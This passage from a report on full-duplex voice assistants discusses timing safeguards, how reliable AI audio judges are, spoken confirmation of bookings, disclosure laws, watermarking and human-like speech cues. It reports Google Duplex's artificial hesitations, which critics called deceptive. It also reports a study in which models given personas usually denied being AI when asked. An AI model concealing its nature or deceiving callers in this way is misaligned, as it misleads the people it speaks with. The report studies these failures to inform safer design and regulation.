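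A timing test could measure how many seconds of unsafe speech users hear before a safeguard acts, and how often the system speaks during a pause after a user discloses something distressing. Software can take both measurements from a recording with separate channels, if someone has marked the relevant moments.

### How well AI judges listen

Judging tone, or whether a reply suited it, requires a listener. People are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models that accept audio. *ParaS2S* (2025) reports that these AI judges tend to infer a speaker's tone from the words. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) used 5,175 pairs of recordings to compare AI judges with humans on features such as style, speed and emphasis. The AI judges trailed by 32 percentage points on average and did especially badly when the right answer was a tie.

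Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, kept the words the same and varied only the emotion or when it changed. The model acting as judge had to choose the more suitable of two replies. Some models did well when they heard both versions side by side but much worse when they heard only one, as a judge of a real conversation would.

On single utterances, seven students chose correctly only 54 to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so an AI judge's failures there mean little. The test is more trustworthy on longer conversations, in which the user became frustrated at different points, because four students scored between 88 and 94% on them. The AI judges were especially unreliable on these conversations.

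*SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) reported more favourable results, with an AI judge's rankings correlating with human rankings at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. But a ranking averages many judgements, so it can be right even when many of them are wrong. Such rankings are good enough for comparing products, but a safeguard on a live call has to judge that particular call correctly.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons et al., 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three human raters on 209 recordings. For six of eight qualities, Gemini's rating was within one point of the human average, on a five-point scale, in at least 60% of recordings. Much of this agreement was easy to achieve. For example, the average human rating for accent handling was 4.88, so a judge that always answered "5" would have done well.

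The study also scored interruptions, but only for clicks and distortion during overlaps, not for whether the system should have stopped speaking. When the researchers distorted eight clips, human ratings of audio clarity fell every time, while Gemini's never did. Sayyad and colleagues work at Salesforce, which uses these judges on its own voice agents, and they recommend keeping human spot checks. Their results don't show whether an AI judge can recognise bad turn-taking.

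### The user as supervisor

Users are the other check on a voice agent, particularly when it can spend money or change records. A text agent can stop before a sensitive action, and OpenAI's tools let it wait until a person approves. But Pydantic, which makes software for building agents, says in its documentation that "a live conversation has nowhere to pause". In voice, an action that needs approval doesn't run unless the developer has supplied code that decides immediately. Pydantic's example approves small refunds automatically and rejects the rest, which is quick but replaces the user's judgement with a rule.

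When the system asks the user aloud, the answer can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* notes that "yes" may confirm a booking, acknowledge a question or refer to an earlier suggestion. In full-duplex conversation it may also be a backchannel. Suppose the rail system says, "I can book the ten fifteen on Saturday for £64, with no refunds," and the caller murmurs "yeah" after "Saturday". The caller is only showing that they are listening, and hasn't yet heard the price.

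OpenAI's sample instructions for an appointment line require the caller to confirm the exact slot before the system books it. If the caller changes the date, the earlier confirmation no longer counts. OpenAI also tells developers to enforce these rules in their own software, because an action may go through even when the spoken reply is a refusal.

When a user interrupts GPT-Live, it can stop speaking while its background work continues. A caller who says "no, wait" during a booking and then hears silence would reasonably assume that the booking had stopped too. The system needs to cancel the booking separately and then tell the caller whether the cancellation worked.

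These practices are sensible, but OpenAI's guides support them with examples, not with experiments on whether they help people catch more mistakes. Listeners also may not check what they hear. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment, participants who heard medical advice often gave up their own diagnosis, although nobody was rushing them.

A deliberate pause before an action might give users time to notice an error, but a caller may take the silence for a slow connection. A question such as "Shall I book that?" at least calls for an answer. For an expensive purchase, a written summary with a confirmation button would be safer still, since the user can reread it and can't approve it by murmuring.

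Researchers could compare these options by having a voice agent read back bookings, some with the wrong day or price. They would randomly assign participants to a pause, a spoken question or a written summary, and vary how quickly the agent talks. They would mainly measure the share of planted errors that people caught before the booking went through.

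## Disclosure and whether machines should imitate human timing

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demonstrated Duplex, a system that phones businesses to make bookings. He played recordings of its calls to a hair salon and a restaurant, where the people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to software. When the salon worker said "give me one second", the voice replied "mmm-hmm", according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Confirms Controversial Duplex AI Will Identify Itself to Humans* (2018). The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" that Google had added an "ummm" and an "aaah" to deceive the person on the other end, Fortune (2018) reported.

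*Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) gives more practical reasons for these sounds. Despite its name, Duplex was a cascaded system. An "uh" could cover the join between two mismatched pieces of speech, or fill a wait while the software was working. Duplex could reply to a simple "hello?" in under 0.1 seconds by using faster, less reliable models, usually with a more hesitant answer. The engineers sometimes added delay after a complicated sentence because it made the conversation feel more natural.

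Some of the hesitation therefore reflected actual processing or uncertain speech recognition, but the added delay was artificial because the software could have answered sooner.

Within days Google promised to build in disclosure. In June it said Duplex would identify itself as an automated assistant at the start of a call and mention that it was recording (Nakashima, 2018, *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*). But in a real call that VentureBeat recorded that November, Duplex said only that it was calling "from Google" and that the call might be recorded (*Google duplex robot calls restaurants businesses transparency*, 2018).

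### What the law requires

Duplex's disclosure was voluntary, so Google could choose the wording. Lawmakers have since made some disclosures compulsory, mostly about who or what is speaking.

| Rule | Live voice agents it reaches | What people must be told | Limits on manner of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Nearly all that talk to the public | That they are dealing with AI | None, but a human-sounding voice makes an exemption less likely |
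| California's bot law | Only those used to deceive buyers or voters, and perhaps not on the phone | That it is a bot | None |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Voice companions, but not bots used only for customer service | That it is AI, if a reasonable person would be misled | None, though human-like features are part of the definition |
| US robocall ruling | AI voices that call mobile or home phones | Who is responsible for the call | None |

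The European rule is the broadest. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they are the best indication of how regulators will apply the rule. For phone calls, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant", with reminders in longer conversations where appropriate. A distinctive tone can support the statement but can't replace it, and the word "assistant" alone is too vague. An agent that makes bookings must also disclose whom it is acting for, so saying only that a call comes "from Google" would not be enough.

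The Commission considers speech patterns and tone of voice only when judging whether it is obvious that the speaker is AI. A robotic voice makes it more obvious. A provider can't rely on the exemption for obvious cases if the system's users include children or other vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious, so a rail enquiry line would almost certainly need the spoken notice whatever its voice sounded like. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. That ban could cover a manner of speaking in an extreme case, but not an ordinary "um".

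In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the Act, but the duty to tell people they are talking to AI still started in August. Within Article 50, the regulation delayed the separate duty to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The rules on making watermark detectors work across companies start on 2 February 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*.

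California's bot law is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the conversation in order to sell something or influence a vote. A rail agent that gave honest information in a human-sounding voice would not break it. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) notes that the law defines a bot as an "automated online account". It is doubtful whether that includes a voice on an ordinary phone line. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

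The California Legislature's companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake the companion for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is not. The operator must always tell users it knows to be minors that the companion is not human, and must remind them at least every three hours in continuing conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

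In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A company therefore generally needs permission before an AI voice calls a mobile or home phone, even if the voice can hold a conversation. The consent rule doesn't cover calls that customers make to a company, or a booking call to a restaurant's landline. The caller has to name the business responsible, but doesn't have to reveal that the voice is AI. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring that disclosure, with an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls. The US Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, which makes the ruling less binding.

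### Whether an AI admits it when asked

The European Commission also expects a system to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. In *Disclosure by Design* (March 2026), Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models do this. They asked six models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", in text, and also tested two of them, GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, in speech. They paired each version with 35 sets of instructions and ran each pairing ten times, for a total of 7,000 text tests per model. For the spoken tests, they repeated everything with six synthetic voices. An evasive answer counted as a failure.

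| Type of instruction | Example | How often models disclosed in text |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | "You are a helpful assistant." | Nearly always for most models, but much less for Hume's EVI |
| Role | Be Jane, who is 20 | Less than half the time for most models |
| Role, without breaking character | Be Jane and stay in character whatever happens | Less often again |
| Role, with an order to conceal | Be Jane and never say you are AI | Less than 1.5% of the time for every model |

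The second row matters most for ordinary products, because companies often give a phone agent a name and a personality. That agent could then deny being AI even if the company never told it to lie. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" increased disclosure in some conditions, but when the agent was also told to conceal that it was AI, disclosure stayed below 25% and was often zero.

GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text under every type of instruction, while the results for Hume's EVI were mixed. Two models are too few to show how speech affects disclosure in general.

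Some of the role instructions included about 200 extra words on the character's personality and way of speaking, such as trailing off now and then or saying "I dunno". These longer versions generally reduced disclosure, especially in the plain role condition, although they didn't mention identity. So instructions to talk like a person may make a model less likely to admit to being AI. But the extra words also gave the character hobbies and a mood, so the way of speaking may not be the cause.

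The use of GPT-4o to grade the answers is a minor limitation, because it agreed with human graders on 198 of 200. A bigger limitation is that each test was a single question in English. A suspicious caller would probably ask again, and the study doesn't show whether the second answer would be more honest. The models also predate GPT-Live.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to train disclosure into the model, because a company that builds on the model can leave out a label, and a phone call has no screen to put one on. They considered a standard phrase that would make any AI identify itself, but rejected it because fraudsters would know what to disable and many people would never learn it. Their own approach still depends on someone thinking to ask, which a parent probably won't do during a call from what sounds like their kidnapped child.

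### Why a watermark doesn't help during a call

Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried SynthID, an inaudible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI also offers a public tool that checks audio files for it.

A simple watermark shows how such a mark can be inaudible to people but detectable by software. Suppose x is the sound wave, as a series of numbers, and w is a secret random pattern of +1s and −1s. The developer adds a very faint copy of the pattern, with strength a:

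y = x + a·w

The detector multiplies the marked sound by the same pattern and takes the average:

average of (y × w) = a + average of (x × w)

The speech is unrelated to the pattern, so the last term shrinks towards zero as the clip gets longer, and a remains. In unmarked speech, the whole average shrinks towards zero. SynthID uses a more elaborate method. Google DeepMind explained in 2023 that the audio version adds the mark to a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time, and then converts the result back into sound.

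A restaurant worker who answers a call from an AI hears none of this. To use OpenAI's tool, the worker would have to record the call and submit the file, and by then the booking would be over. Gausen and colleagues report that detecting watermarks in streaming audio is still an open problem because of the delay and the computing power required. The watermark also has to survive phone-line compression, and a fraudster can choose a model that doesn't add one. A phone company might one day run a detector during calls, but someone would still have to turn a detected watermark into a warning that customers notice.

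The European Commission therefore considers a watermark alone insufficient to tell people they are talking to AI. It may waive the marking requirement for live content that nobody records or stores, if marking isn't technically feasible and the people exposed to the content know it is AI. Watermarks are more useful for recordings that circulate later, which are also the concern of the California AI Transparency Act. That law's requirements for hidden and visible marks took effect on 2 August 2026, after the delay described in Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025).

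### The case for human timing

None of these rules settles whether a voice that has announced itself as AI should say "um". Those who favour human timing mostly argue that it makes machines easier to talk to. Leviathan and Matias complained that automated phone systems force callers to adjust to the machine. OpenAI makes much the same case for GPT-Live, which it designed to wait while a user thinks instead of cutting in. Emma had to stop saying "oui" so that ChatGPT would keep reading, which is the kind of adjustment that human timing could spare users.

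Bad timing affects some people more than others. In 2023 Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple published a survey of 61 people who stutter. Respondents wanted to use speech recognition but reported that it frequently cut them off. The researchers used recordings from another 91 people who stutter to adjust a speech recogniser so that it cut speakers off 79% less often.

The system helped by waiting longer, though it was not full-duplex and didn't sound any more human. Someone whose speech blocks for two seconds needs a listener much more patient than average. This supports timing that adapts to the speaker, since a model that copied the typical 200-millisecond gap could make things worse for people who stutter.

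The argument is different when an AI speaks on someone's behalf. Leviathan and Matias suggested that Duplex could make calls for people with hearing impairments or people who don't speak the local language. The person who answers such a call hasn't agreed to be patient and may hang up on a voice that takes three seconds to reply, so the machine needs to produce close to human timing as well as tolerate it. People who cannot use a screen also depend on sound to know whether a system is still there, while a sighted user might see an icon.

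### The case against

In *Mirages* (2023), Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues list hesitations, tone and accent among the vocal features that lead people to attribute human qualities to a dialogue system. They argue that developers often add such features without considering whether the task needs them. A booking system can ask for a date without imitating human hesitation.

Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West argue in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025) that telling people not to humanise these systems will increasingly fail because the systems now behave in human-like ways. They warn of "anthropomorphic seduction", in which a system appears to have empathy or understanding that it lacks. They accept some human-like design because it can make a system easier to use.

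Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is more categorical. In an August 2025 essay, he warned that AI that merely seems conscious will lead people to campaign for its rights, and he urged companies to build useful AI that shows as few signs of consciousness as possible. The signs he lists include memory, an empathetic personality and claims to have experiences, but not turn-taking. The essay therefore supports removing a sympathetic sigh much more clearly than delaying an answer.

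Both sides could accept a spoken notice at the start of the call, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Much of the anger about Duplex arose because people didn't know they were talking to a machine, and a notice would have dealt with that. Someone who opens ChatGPT Voice already knows. But people can respond socially to software and become attached to it even when they know what it is, so a notice doesn't remove the concerns of Abercrombie, Peter and their colleagues. It is still unclear how much timing contributes to these responses.

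### Making the voice sound artificial

One compromise is to leave the timing alone and change the sound. In early 2025 the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed that every talking AI should pass its voice through a ring modulator, the device that gave many robots in old films and television programmes their buzzing voices. It multiplies the voice by a steady low tone:

output(t) = voice(t) × sin(2πft)

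Each frequency in the voice splits in two, so with a 50-hertz tone, a component at 200 hertz is replaced by components at 150 and 250 hertz. Schneier and Raghavan suggested a tone between 30 and 80 hertz, mixed in at a noticeable level. The effect works live with almost no delay, so it wouldn't slow replies or interfere with interruptions.

The sound would remind the listener throughout the call, unlike a notice at the start, and someone handed the phone halfway through would hear it too. It would probably work as a label, since listeners in Li and colleagues' test recognised most artificial voices even without one. It might not make people more careful, because the machine-like voice in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment changed almost as many minds as the human-like one.

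The proposal has drawbacks. The buzz could make speech harder to follow for people with hearing loss, and somebody should test this before making it compulsory. People who speak through a communication device would also sound like robots to everyone they called. The European Commission exempts assistive speech from its marking rules, and a rule on robotic voices would need the same exemption. Fraudsters would ignore the rule, and people who had come to expect every AI to buzz might trust a smooth voice too readily.

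### Drawing the line cue by cue

The other compromise is to keep the timing that helps people coordinate and drop whatever suggests feeling. Whether that is possible depends on the cue.

Yielding to an interruption is the easiest case. When the rail caller says "Sorry, Saturday", the system should stop talking, which implies nothing about its inner life. Designers can leave out the human habit of getting louder or stretching a word to keep the turn, because it suggests a speaker who minds not being heard. A system that needs to finish a safety warning can keep talking at its normal volume and pace.

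Gaps are harder because speech always has them, and a gap of any length suggests something to the listener. After "Which platform?", the system can answer as soon as it is ready. After "Was I wrong to leave?", if the system waits as long as a person would, the user gets useful room to go on, but the system also seems to be weighing the question. The same silence has both effects, so designers can't separate them. They can still have the system wait only when the user may have more to say, rather than adding a delay just to make it appear thoughtful, as Google did with Duplex, but listeners would have no way to check the reason for a pause.

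For backchannels, the relevant distinction is between continuers and assessments. A designer could keep "mhm" to show that the system is still listening, and drop "oh no" and laughter. This would matter little on a booking line. In a long personal conversation the loss could be greater, because a listener's reactions may help people tell their stories. A soft tone might replace even the "mhm", though nobody seems to have compared the two. Much of the benefit comes from recognising the user's own backchannels, as with Emma, who needed ChatGPT only to understand her "oui".

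An "um" is also useful because it fills a delay and shows that more speech is coming. But "Let me check" does the same, so the case for dropping "um" is fairly strong, at least when the system is looking up a train. The case is weaker for a half-second delay, which is too short for a phrase, though a brief silence would usually be enough.

These distinctions are easier to state than to build into a model that learned its timing from recordings of people. Moshi, for example, has no separate setting for sympathy. Developers who write synthetic training dialogues could leave the unwanted sounds out of the scripts. In a model like Moshi, they could also block "um" and "oh no" in the text stream, but this wouldn't prevent a sigh or a sympathetic tone, which may appear only in the audio.
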